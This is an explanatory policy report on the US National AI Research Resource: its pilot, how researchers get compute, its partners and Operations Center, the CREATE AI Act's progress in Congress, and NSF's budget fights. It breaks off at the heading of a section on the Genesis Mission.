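# The National AI Research Resource and public funding of AI research in the United States: who supports it, and does it serve safety or capabilities?

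## What is the National AI Research Resource, and how does it work?

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a United States government programme that gives researchers and teachers, mostly at universities and non-profits, access to computing power, data, software and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides most federal funding for academic computer science, leads the programme. NSF counts 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, non-profits and foundations as partners. The programme opened in January 2024 as a trial called the NAIRR pilot, and by mid-2026 it had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states, as Bruch reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026).

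NSF gives the programme four goals: to speed up AI and AI-assisted discovery, to train more people, to widen the use of AI resources, and to advance AI "interpretability, security and trust". Projects on faster discovery and on trustworthy AI use the same machines, so whether NAIRR mainly makes AI safer or more powerful depends a good deal on who gets computing time and what they do with it.

### Computing that universities cannot buy

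Compute is the processing power used to train, run or study AI models. People measure it in arithmetic operations or in hours on specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. An NVIDIA H100, a GPU found in several of the pilot's machines, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, so it performs about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour at full speed. Engineers sometimes shorten "FLOP per second" to "FLOPs", which can be confusing. For example, NSF's partner list credits the chip company Cerebras with up to four "exaFLOPs" of compute, meaning a speed of 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

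By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, trained on a trillion tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12, or about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If each H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed, training takes around 29,000 chip-hours, which is more than three years on one chip or about five days on 256. Studying a finished model takes less computation, but it can still require more hardware than a university department has. Just loading a model with 400 billion parameters at two bytes each takes 800 gigabytes of memory, as much as ten standard H100s hold.

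Few universities own such equipment. The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the plan behind the programme, described access to computing and data as concentrated in large companies, rich universities and national laboratories. It linked this to a "brain drain" of top researchers into a few corporations. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise describes large-scale computing as "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics and many startups", as quoted in policy news from the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

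Safety research and capabilities research compete for this computing. Safety research is meant to make AI systems understandable, reliable, secure against misuse or responsive to human intentions. One example, from NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, is the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, a facility for examining the computations inside large language models. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same at lower cost. The same update features a team training a model to recognise crop pests and plant diseases, using more than 134 million captioned images.

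Some projects count as both safety and capabilities work. In *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, Bates describes doctoral students at the University of Utah who are testing whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, remain accurate and trustworthy. This research tests reliability, and a good result would also speed the spread of cheaper models.

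### From a 2020 law to a lasting programme

Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who direct Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, called for a national resource in 2019, according to Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource (NAIRR)*. Congress responded in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defence act. It required NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force. According to the U.S. Code's *National AI Research Resource Task Force*, the task force had to investigate whether such a resource was feasible and advisable, and propose a roadmap for building it.

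The group started work in June 2021 with twelve members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. It held 11 public meetings and released its final plan on 24 January 2023, which the White House announced in *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023).

The plan would cost $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would buy the resources themselves, in three rounds of $750 million, one every two years, so the newest machines would never be more than about two years old. Each round of equipment would last six years. Another $55 million to $65 million a year would pay for an independent operating entity to run the resource day to day, and $5 million a year would pay for outside evaluation. Federal agencies would choose and fund the providers, and the operating entity, which would not own most of the computers,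 would combine the providers' machines into one service with a single portal.

The NAIRR Task Force first asked Congress for an authorization, a law that creates a programme or permits spending on it, and an appropriation, the separate law that provides the money. The authorizing bill, the CREATE AI Act, had not passed by autumn 2026, though the House Science Committee (2026) had a revised text that June.

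The current resource grew out of a pilot that the plan offered as a side option, to run alongside the main construction and get resources to researchers sooner. President Biden's order on AI, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 30 October 2023, gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot. NSF opened it four days before the deadline, on 24 January 2024, with the announcement *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024), exactly a year after the task force released its plan.

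President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, now marks it as defunct. The order had set a deadline, but the pilot continued without it because NSF was already funding most of the machines and didn't need a presidential order to share time on them. In July 2025 the AI Action Plan endorsed the programme, recommending "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations".

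NSF issued *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* on 2 September 2025, inviting bids to run a permanent operations center. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but it kept taking applications while NSF chose an operator. NSF announced the award in September 2026.

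The programme's "permanent" status does not guarantee its funding. NSF can renew the award for a second five years, but the money depends on the agency's priorities and available funds, and no statute obliges a future administration to continue. The names are also unsettled. After an executive order of 29 September 2026, NSF is adding the term "super intelligence" to its communications, but its new page, *Super Intelligence*, still lists the programme as the "National AI Research Resource Pilot".

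### How a researcher gets computing time

An applicant begins at the pilot's website, which has four standing calls for applications. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides from the pilot's staff, explains them. Most scientists use the general research call. A classroom call serves courses and training. Start-up projects give newcomers up to three months on a single resource to test their code, and applicants get an answer in two weeks. "Deep partnerships" pair a team with a company that wants to collaborate on the research.

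The entry conditions are light. The project must have an AI component, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. Only a few machines are restricted to US citizens. The team must use its allocation within 12 months and make its results openly available.

The application is less than three pages long and describes the scientific goal, the computing and technical support the project needs, and the team's experience. It requests access to resources rather than a grant, so the team must fund salaries from elsewhere. Applicants have trouble with the estimate of computing needs, which they must derive step by step in the units of the resource they want: GPU-hours, tokens, cloud credits or dollars.

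The slides give the example of a course with 150 students. Each student needs a simple online notebook for 6 hours a week over 18 weeks, or 16,200 hours in total for the class. For the final project, each student also needs a GPU for 10 hours a week over two weeks, or 3,000 GPU-hours for the class. The cloud system in the example charges 32 units an hour for that GPU, so the instructor asks for 96,000 units.

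Reviewers meet about once a month, and at least two of them read each proposal. They judge six things:

- fit with the pilot's focus areas
- readiness to start
- technical feasibility
- need for the pilot's resources
- the team's experience
- the soundness of the estimate

The focus areas are broad. One combines "AI methods that enable scientific discovery" with work on interpretability, security and trust. Others cover automation, sensitive data, simulation, open-source tools and training. Proposals on other AI topics are eligible but have lower priority. The first call for proposals, in early 2024, was narrower. Dillon (2024) described it as aimed at projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and the NAIRR Pilot expected those projects to finish within six months.

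Proposals that pass review go to a matching committee with a representative from every resource provider. The committee decides which machine or service each project gets and how much of it, and can cut a request or move it to other hardware. A proposal with a good review may still get no machine time. Applicants who want only government machines can ask to have their proposals hidden from the companies that provide resources.

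Much of the rationing happens at this stage. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on requests in 2024, but supply was limited. When NSF announced the first 35 awards, its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, told reporters that 50 projects had passed review and that there were not enough resources for all of them, MeriTalk reported.

Applicants get a decision within three months, and setting up their accounts then takes one to three weeks. In one allocation, David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas to train AI models of how proteins interact. Lead researchers later file progress reports, and the pilot publishes their names and allocations on its website.

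### Who supplies the machines, models and data

The pilot mostly allocates resources that already existed or that companies have donated. Its main resources are academic supercomputers that NSF funded before or alongside the pilot, including Delta and DeltaAI in Illinois, Expanse in San Diego, Bridges-2 in Pittsburgh, Anvil at Purdue and Vista in Texas. In the first round, 27 of the 35 projects ran on NSF-funded systems, according to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects*. Some of these computers also serve researchers from other NSF programmes, so the pilot can allocate only part of their capacity.

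Other agencies mostly contribute data and expertise. NASA, the ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, the Geological Survey and the patent office offer datasets. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead NAIRR Secure, the part of the programme for confidential data such as health records.

The private contributions vary a great deal in size and in the strings attached. NSF lists these among others:

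| Partner | Commitment to the pilot |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million in support, of which $24 million is time on its DGX Cloud |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits on its Azure cloud, plus access to models |
| Voltage Park | One million GPU-hours |
| Vocareum | $2.4 million in online notebooks and cloud resources for 20,000 students |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects; up to $250,000 in model access for historically Black colleges and minority-serving institutions |
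| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours towards training a foundation model for science |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 researchers working on climate change |

A donation of this kind is a fixed amount that shrinks as projects use it. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* warns applicants that resources may leave the pilot once projects have claimed them. By January 2026, Dahan and colleagues had listed NVIDIA's cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud under the heading "On Pause". NVIDIA's cloud had been the largest item with a dollar value on NSF's list. Federal machines are a steadier source because they keep providing computing hours until they wear out or NSF retires them.

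NSF has also paid for new pilot hardware at the Illinois center, including 208 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips and eight servers with eight H200 GPUs each. ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research* reports that, with these additions, Delta and DeltaAI give pilot projects the equivalent of 2.6 million GPU-hours a year on the older A100 chip, or about 300 A100s running continuously.

### The Operations Center

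The September 2026 award gives the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up and run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. Frank Würthwein, who heads the San Diego center, also directs the Operations Center. Until now, several separately funded teams have run the pilot's website, outreach, reviews and user support, and the new center is meant to bring that work together. It will build a single national portal, coordinate the agencies and companies that supply resources, train and support users, and run a forum where users can report problems.

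In its call for bids, NSF barred the center from spending the money on its own research projects, on buying or operating the computers that researchers use, or on competitions to select new resources. New computing capacity has to come from other budgets. For instance, the Texas center is building a supercomputer called Horizon under a separate NSF project. According to Bates, Horizon will have 100 times the AI computing capability of Frontera, which was NSF's largest system when Horizon's construction was under way.

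NSF wants the new portal running within 12 months of the award, along with a plan for who will handle allocations and user support. The transfer of the pilot's work should be complete at 24 months, when NSF will also review the center's performance. Until then, researchers who apply for computing time will probably notice little change.

At $7 million a year, the center costs about an eighth of what the NAIRR Task Force wanted for its operating entity. This is partly because the center is starting with a smaller job, as other teams still run the allocations. The larger omission is resources, for which the Task Force wanted $2.25 billion and the award provides nothing.

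The pilot has nonetheless grown quickly from a modest base. It had made just over 150 awards by about October 2024. It had connected more than 400 teams and educators after 18 months, and more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students after two years. For September 2026, Bruch gave a figure of about 900 research teams and educators, while NSF reported "over 800" research projects. These are all counts of recipients, not of the computing they used, so a three-month test on one machine can count as much as a year of heavy use.

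## Why do both parties support it, and why is it not yet law?

NAIRR has operated since January 2024 without a law of its own. The CREATE AI Act, short for "Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence", would give it one. Republicans and Democrats have sponsored the bill together since July 2023, and committees have approved it three times, but no version had become law by autumn 2026.

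### From 2023 to 2026

Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, introduced the first House version in July 2023. Two Democrats, Martin Heinrich and Cory Booker, and two Republicans, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, sponsored the Senate version. Eshoo's bill did not initially specify a funding amount. By September 2024 it had 66 co-sponsors from both parties, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024).

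The Senate Commerce Committee voted first, approving the bill 19-7 on 31 July 2024. The seven votes against it stand out because the committee approved that day's other AI bills by voice vote, without a count (Hill Heat, *Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation Committee*, 2024).

The House Science Committee then approved its bill by voice vote on 11 September. It first accepted a rewritten text from Zoe Lofgren of California, its senior Democrat, that authorized $430 million a year for fiscal years 2025 to 2030. The total of $2.58 billion was almost exactly the cost of the NAIRR Task Force's plan. The Senate version still had no figure. Neither bill got a floor vote (FedScoop, *Bipartisan bill to codify AI research resource at NSF gets reboot*, 2025), and both lapsed when that Congress ended.

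Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer reintroduced the House bill in March 2025 as H.R. 2385, without the $430 million. Obernolte, a California Republican, has a graduate degree in AI, and Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has studied for one while in office. The four senators reintroduced their own bill on 29 April 2026 as S. 4441, in a much shorter form.

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 by 29 votes to none. It first adopted a substitute text from Obernolte, which the committee says makes "conforming and technical changes", and an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, to make the programme's resources interoperable. In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026), Lofgren said the bill "was ready for the finish line last congress".

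### What the bill would create

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (H.R. 2385) would give NSF one year from enactment to establish the resource and would divide control of it among three bodies.

The first is a steering subcommittee of federal agencies. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would chair it, choose its members and review the membership at least once a year. The subcommittee would approve the operating plan, review the budget, set performance measures and check the programme against them every year.

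NSF would run a programme management office with at least three full-time employees. The office would hold a competition to select an "Operating Entity", a non-governmental organisation or consortium, and could replace it for poor performance. The operator would do most of the daily work of maintaining the portal, coordinating the machines and data, writing policies, hiring specialists and training users. The arrangement resembles the one NSF has since set up with the San Diego Supercomputer Center, except that the law would require NSF to have an operator and would give the White House a formal role in choosing it.

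Researchers, teachers and students could apply if they are based in the United States and work or study at one of these:

- a university or college
- a non-profit institution
- a federal agency or federally funded research centre
- a small business that has received federal funding
- a consortium of such organisations

The bill's list of eligible users does not include large companies or start-ups that have never had a federal grant or contract, though NSF and the White House science office could add other categories. The bill also excludes anyone who works for, or is authorised to act for, the government of a country listed in defence procurement law, which covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese citizen studying at an American university would not be excluded on nationality alone.

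The bill would require the operator to give "a significant percentage" of each year's computing to projects mainly about privacy, ethics, safety, security, risk mitigation or trustworthiness, and to consider such projects first when demand exceeds supply. It doesn't define "significant". It also covers "other topics" that show a project to be in the public interest, which could include a great deal of medical or climate research.

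The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) keeps the NSF office and roughly the same rules on who may apply, but drops much of the rest.

| | H.R. 2385, as introduced in 2025 | S. 4441, as introduced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House role | Science office director chairs the steering subcommittee | No steering body; the director helps decide which other organisations qualify |
| Outside operator | Required; NSF reviews its work every year | Optional; NSF may delegate tasks to one or more organisations |
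| Purposes | Innovation and AI capabilities; access; research capacity; testing of AI systems | AI research and research that uses AI; workforce skills |
| Computing for safety and similar topics | "A significant percentage" | No requirement |
| Money | No sum; may accept cash, services and property from the private sector | No sum; may accept contributions in kind |

Neither text specifies how large the resource should be. H.R. 2385 requires a long list of offerings, from cloud computing to an interface for structured access to AI models (use through a controlled channel, without a copy of the model), but only "subject to the availability of appropriations". A future Congress could therefore leave the law in place but fund only a website and a small staff. A statute would mainly stop NSF from closing the programme on its own decision.

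### The sponsors' reasons

Republicans put competition with other countries first among their reasons. Young said in a joint statement with the bill's other Senate sponsors that the United States "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China" (Office of Sen. Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans*, 2026). Brian Babin of Texas, the Republican chair of the House Science Committee, warned that the Chinese Communist Party is investing heavily in AI (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). Democrats make a similar argument without naming a rival. Heinrich wants to "maintain our nation's competitive edge", and Beyer spoke of "global competitiveness in trustworthy AI development".

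Both parties also talk about who is left out of AI development. Obernolte has said that the tools for developing AI are "out of reach for most Americans" (MeriTalk, 2025). Senator Rounds pointed to universities in South Dakota, Senator Heinrich to communities in New Mexico and Senator Booker to researchers in New Jersey. The argument is easy to make to constituents because a state with no large AI company can still have a university that needs computing time, and the pilot already had recipients in all 50 states.

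Supporters in both parties worry about the power of the big AI companies. Obernolte, a Republican, fears that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Booker, a Democrat, wants a future for AI research that is not "shaped only by a small number of large companies". Both want to address this by equipping more researchers, and neither the House bill nor the Senate bill restricts what companies may do.

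Only Republicans present that absence of regulation as an advantage. Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, who chaired the House committee in 2024, praised that year's AI bills because "they don't impose regulations and burdensome requirements", according to FedScoop. Rounds and Babin also link the legislation to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which the Democratic sponsors don't mention in their statements.

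Democrats speak more about diversity. Booker mentioned a "more diverse AI research community", and Lofgren's 2024 text encouraged NSF to reach out to groups with little presence in science and engineering. But the findings that open the bill from Obernolte, a Republican, also describe "insufficient diversity" in AI research. The Senate's 2026 bill has no findings section.

Supporters all cite safe and trustworthy AI as a goal, though their emphasis differs somewhat. Obernolte says researchers need these tools "to develop safe and trustworthy AI", and Young talks about harnessing AI's potential while mitigating its risks. Heinrich goes further and wants to "rein in its potential harms".

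In the Senate, however, the sponsors' description of the bill no longer matches its text. *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, from Sen. Martin Heinrich's office, gives the bill four goals, including "safe, reliable, and trustworthy" research and the testing of AI systems. The text of S. 4441 lists only two purposes, research and workforce skills. The words "safe" and "trustworthy" do not appear in it, and testbeds remain only as one item in a list of resources. Heinrich's goals are much closer to those of the House bill, so the law's goals would depend heavily on which text the two chambers settled on.

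Press statements are written to persuade, so they are weak evidence of why members of Congress vote as they do. But they show why the coalition is easy to hold together. A member who mainly wants to outpace China and one who mainly wants a check on the big companies can both vote for the same computing time, and NSF, not Congress, then decides which projects receive it.

### Two presidents

The White House has supported the programme under both parties. The pilot continued after the Biden order that started it was revoked, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorsed it.

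That endorsement from their own president gave Republicans in Congress a reason to vote for a program that began under Biden, and they have used it. Rounds said the CREATE AI Act would help NAIRR "accomplish the objectives" of the plan.

Support from the executive branch may also have made the bill somewhat less urgent. In the spring of 2024, supporters could argue that the pilot would soon run out of funding. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, estimated that it could keep its projects going for "a year, maybe more" without further investment. More than two years later, the pilot is still running, and NSF has been able to set up the Operations Center without new legislation. Members who like the programme can now see it continue whether or not they pass the bill.

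### What a 29-0 vote shows

The House Science Committee passed the CREATE AI Act 29-0 on 25 June, but the vote is limited evidence of strong support because unanimity was normal that day. Of the ten AI bills the committee took up, eight passed without opposition and the other two each had one opponent. At least six members who voted on other bills did not vote on the CREATE AI Act. Three other bills also passed 29-0, so the likeliest explanation is that some members were out of the room.

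The lack of a price tag only partly explains why the vote was easy. The committee voted 33-0 the same day for H.R. 5351, a bill on AI education at NSF that authorizes more than a billion dollars a year, and in 2024 it had approved the CREATE AI Act with an authorization of $430 million a year. These votes were easy for members because an authorization does not spend money and the Science Committee does not write the spending bills. Members disagreed more sharply over details. Two amendments to the education bill failed on recorded votes, one to write NSF's ExpandAI programme into law and another to allow up to eight AI centres at community colleges and vocational schools. Members also put off deciding how much to authorize for CAISI, the government's AI testing office.

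But the Senate committee split 19-7 on a version that had no money in it either, so the objections cannot all have been about cost. Seven opponents matter more in the Senate than they would in the House, because minor bills usually pass the Senate by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Without it, the leadership has to spend days of floor time on a bill.

Sponsorship is another rough measure of support. LegiScan's *US HB2385* listed 26 Democrats and 9 Republicans as sponsors of the House bill in early September 2026, about half the number that Eshoo's bill had two years before. The bill has some Republican support, but nine is a small share of a party that holds the House majority. The committee vote is good evidence that few members object to NAIRR in principle, but much weaker evidence of how many would give up something else to pay for it.

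### Permission to spend

Even when an authorization names a sum, it only permits the spending. Congress provides the money in a second step, an appropriation, usually through one of twelve annual spending bills that different committees write. Appropriators can provide all of the authorized amount, part of it or none.

H.R. 5351, the education bill, for example, authorizes $1,055 million a year for five years, or about $5.3 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that this would lead to $2.8 billion of spending by 2031 and another $2.1 billion afterwards, assuming Congress appropriates the full amount each year. If Congress appropriates nothing, the bill would lead to no spending and the programmes would not go ahead.

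Congress can also fund a programme before authorizing it. Heinrich put $30 million for NAIRR into the Senate's spending bill for fiscal year 2025, although no law authorized the programme. That was about 7% of the annual figure the House committee had just approved. Congress did not enact the bill and instead extended earlier funding levels for the year.

H.R. 2385 specifies no sum, so its sponsors are relying on existing budgets and gifts. Agencies on the steering subcommittee could contribute their own resources or funding, and a new section lets the programme accept cash, services and property from the private sector. The sponsors said this would avoid "a massive new federal expenditure", as quoted in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) by the Computing Research Association (CRA). CRA, which represents computing researchers in universities and industry and had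 backed the idea of NAIRR for years, attributed the change to the tight federal budget and the cuts that agencies expected.

CRA worried that because the bill says the NSF director "shall establish" the resource, NSF would have to do so even if Congress appropriated no money for it. The money would then have to come from the rest of NSF's budget, which mostly pays for research grants. CRA thought private donations were unlikely to make up the difference, and it even asked whether computing researchers should want the programme on those terms.

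The doubt about donations is justified. NVIDIA and Microsoft pledged a combined $50 million in one-off gifts, less than an eighth of what the 2024 House bill would have authorized for a single year.

It is harder to judge whether the resource would take money from NSF's other grants. So far NSF has mostly shared machines it had already paid for and made modest awards, such as the one for the Operations Center. These draw on the agency's existing funds, as CRA predicted, but are too small to displace much other research. The trade-off would become serious if a law required NSF to run something like the Task Force's design without new money. S. 4441 partly avoids this problem because it doesn't mandate an operator or set a minimum list of cloud services and data repositories. But it too would give NSF a duty without specifying an amount of funding.

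Both bills offer one small source of income outside the appropriations process. NSF could charge some users for access and keep the fees, as long as a free tier remained. Under H.R. 2385, for example, a small company might pay the cost of hours beyond its free allowance. But the fees are unlikely to pay for many machines, because the main users would be university researchers and students, who already have trouble paying for computing.

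Lofgren suggested another source of money at the June meeting, saying that the education bill would "serve to fund the National AI Initiative", the name she had just used for NAIRR. If she meant that some of the bill's billion dollars a year could go to NAIRR, the money would still depend on the same second step, and it would have to come out of a bill about scholarships, teaching and workforce training.

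### A larger bill to carry it

Congress passes few small science bills on their own, even popular ones, because floor time is scarce. Leaders tend to combine them into a package or attach them to a bill that has to pass. CRA judged in 2025 that the CREATE AI Act would need such a package, as it had in the previous Congress. In September 2024, DLA Piper had identified two bills that were likely to carry it, an end-of-year spending deal and the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. There is a precedent for the second route, since the 2020 law that created the NAIRR Task Force passed as part of the defence act.

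The defence bill has had more difficulty than usual this year. The House passed its version for fiscal year 2027 by only 216 to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026), but the two chambers still had to agree on a common version. Negotiators often add unrelated bills at that stage, but with a margin of four votes in the House, they have reason to avoid additions that might lose them support. A research programme with no stated cost would be among the safer additions, though it would compete with many other bills for space.

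Obernolte also hopes to pass NAIRR as part of a larger bill. In June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). NAIRR takes up one section, 423. Section 121, on the "federalization" of state laws that regulate how companies develop AI models, is far more contentious.

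The draft would override, or "preempt", such state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI, but the draft would displace laws on frontier model safety in California, New York and Illinois, and a California rule requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. In exchange, federal law would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, and the largest developers would face independent audits twice a year, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

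Including NAIRR in this draft is a gamble. Congressional leaders do find floor time for broad AI bills, and a section on research computing may help attract members who care little about the rest. But the section would fail if the bill were defeated over the preemption of state laws, which has nothing to do with NAIRR. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the CREATE AI Act in 2025, called preemption a "generational mistake" and ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Members of Congress who support the research programme could also oppose the bill that contains it.

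The committee vote on H.R. 2385 on 25 June, three weeks after the draft came out, kept open the option of passing the bill separately. In early September, LegiScan still listed that vote as the bill's last action. As of June, AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) showed no action on the Senate bill since its introduction in April. MeriTalk noted that the proposals will expire unless both chambers pass a bill and the president signs it by the end of December 2026. The sponsors would then have to introduce new bills in January and win new committee votes, while NSF's five-year award to the San Diego center would continue.

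## What other public money for AI research is there?

NAIRR depends on the general budget of the National Science Foundation, which the White House and Congress have fought over since 2025. Meanwhile, the government has started several other programmes that offer scientists AI computing, data or grants. Most aim to speed up science, and the few with safety as a stated purpose are much smaller.

### NSF's total budget

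For fiscal year 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the Trump administration asked Congress to give NSF $3.9 billion, a cut of 56.9%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Congress instead enacted $8.75 billion, down from $9.06 billion the year before, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for a July hearing. AIP's *FY2026 National Science Foundation* notes that the 2025 total includes $234 million of emergency construction money that the administration declined to spend. Without that money, the drop is less than 1%.

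In April 2026 the administration again proposed cutting NSF's budget, requesting $3.96 billion for fiscal year 2027, plus $900 million for an Antarctic research ship. NSF estimated that under this budget it would fund 7% of the proposals it receives, down from 18%.

The House Appropriations Committee voted 32-28 in May to give NSF $7 billion, a cut of about 20% (O'Toole, *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*). The Senate committee's draft, published only on 12 November, proposed a modest increase (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). In early December neither version was law, and NSF was running on a stopgap measure due to expire on 11 December. Stopgaps generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending and keep them from starting new programmes.

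### Was AI spared?

The administration's 2027 request would cut AI much less than the rest of NSF. It includes $655.2 million for AI across the agency, about a sixth of the total. NSF has usually described its AI spending as a little over $700 million a year, so AI would lose a small share of its money, while the agency as a whole would lose more than half. The House Science Committee points out that the request is below the 2025 level for AI and every other priority field, including quantum science and biotechnology.

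The request for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, favours AI more clearly. Its AI funding would rise from $56 million to $73 million, while funding for quantum work would fall by $28 million and for biotechnology by $19 million. NIST's total budget would shrink by 54%, though about two-thirds of that cut comes from the end of one-off projects that Congress added for 2026.

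These are requests, and Congress has already rejected a similar one. How NSF used its 2026 money is better evidence, but it leaves AI's position less clear. *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by up to 30%* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that in June a unit of the mathematics and physical sciences directorate learned that its budget for the year was 30% below the 2025 level of $260 million, and that the biology directorate lost $200 million. Congress had ordered that no directorate fall more than 5% below its 2024 level.

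In *IMHO*, Widder (2026) analyzes NSF's accounts and compares 2024 with 2026, two years in which the research account was the same size. The directorate for technology and partnerships, which works with companies and pays for applied research, grew by 46%, from $618 million to $901 million. The six older research directorates lost a total of $860 million, or 16%, and every one ended below the floor Congress had set. One of the six is the computing directorate, which leads NAIRR and funds a large part of academic AI research. Its losses were smaller than those of the social sciences, which fell by 40%, but AI researchers who relied on ordinary computing grants were not protected from the cuts.

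### Did new AI programmes replace older grants?

New initiatives took money from older grants, but most of it does not seem to have gone to AI programmes. By September, NSF expected to issue 46% fewer grants in fiscal year 2026 than its average for 2021 to 2024. AIP, citing *Nature*, attributes the drop mainly to $1 billion that the White House was withholding for a project called Grand Research Challenges. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a later *New York Times* report that put the withheld money at $1.4 billion, about a fifth of NSF's main research budget.

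Unnamed NSF staff suspected that the June cuts were meant to free money for X-Labs, a $1.5 billion scheme to fund independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs. The 2026 budget included no money for it. X-Labs may later fund AI work, but the first proposals it invited were on quantum systems and scientific instruments, according to AIP's *The Week of May 18, 2026* (2026). The programmes that are plainly about AI are too small to explain a shortfall of this size. The NAIRR Operations Center, for example, costs $7 million a year.

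A larger appropriation would therefore not guarantee more grants, for AI or any other field. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* argues that unless the bills include stronger protections, the administration will keep delaying and redirecting research money. The foundation is an advocacy group with a stake in the outcome, but NSF's handling of the 5% floor supports its concern.

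The administration also wants to close NSF's social science directorate, according to APS News (2026). Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit* reports that researchers sued in November to stop the phase-out of an office that funds 64% of the country's social science research. Closing the directorate would leave less public money for social scientists to study how AI affects work, politics and personal relationships.

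### Regional hubs that must find their own computers

In August 2026, NSF announced the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, its newest programme for widening access to AI computing. The programme will support up to ten groups of universities, each covering a state or a region, and will pay for almost everything except the computers. About $100 million is available, and each hub can expect between $4 million and $12 million over five years. The full rules are in NSF's *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026).

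A hub's members must raise the money for chips, storage, software and cloud services from state governments, companies, philanthropies and their own institutions. NSF pays for staff to run the machines and help scientists use them, coordination among the members, teacher training and course writing. For a hub with $10 million, that comes to $2 million a year, perhaps enough for a team of ten.

The program is meant to use a small federal sum to attract a larger one from partners. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said the partners would reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone. NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Dell are among the companies that plan to support participants. The arrangement suits regions with a rich university or a state government willing to contribute. Poor regions need a hub more, but they must show that they already have computing resources,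 or are acquiring them, before NSF will pay for people to run them.

The programme has three goals: wider access to computing, faster scientific discovery with AI, and a workforce trained to use AI in science. None of them concerns the safety of AI systems. The staff that NSF will fund include cybersecurity specialists, but their job is to protect the hub's computers. Each hub will write its own procedure for allocating computing time, so a hub could favour safety projects, though the rules contain no instruction to do so.

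The hubs are supposed to share resources and experience with NAIRR, and can connect their machines to national networks so users can use spare capacity elsewhere. The first proposals were due on 4 November 2026, and NSF will accept new ones every November.

### The Genesis Mission

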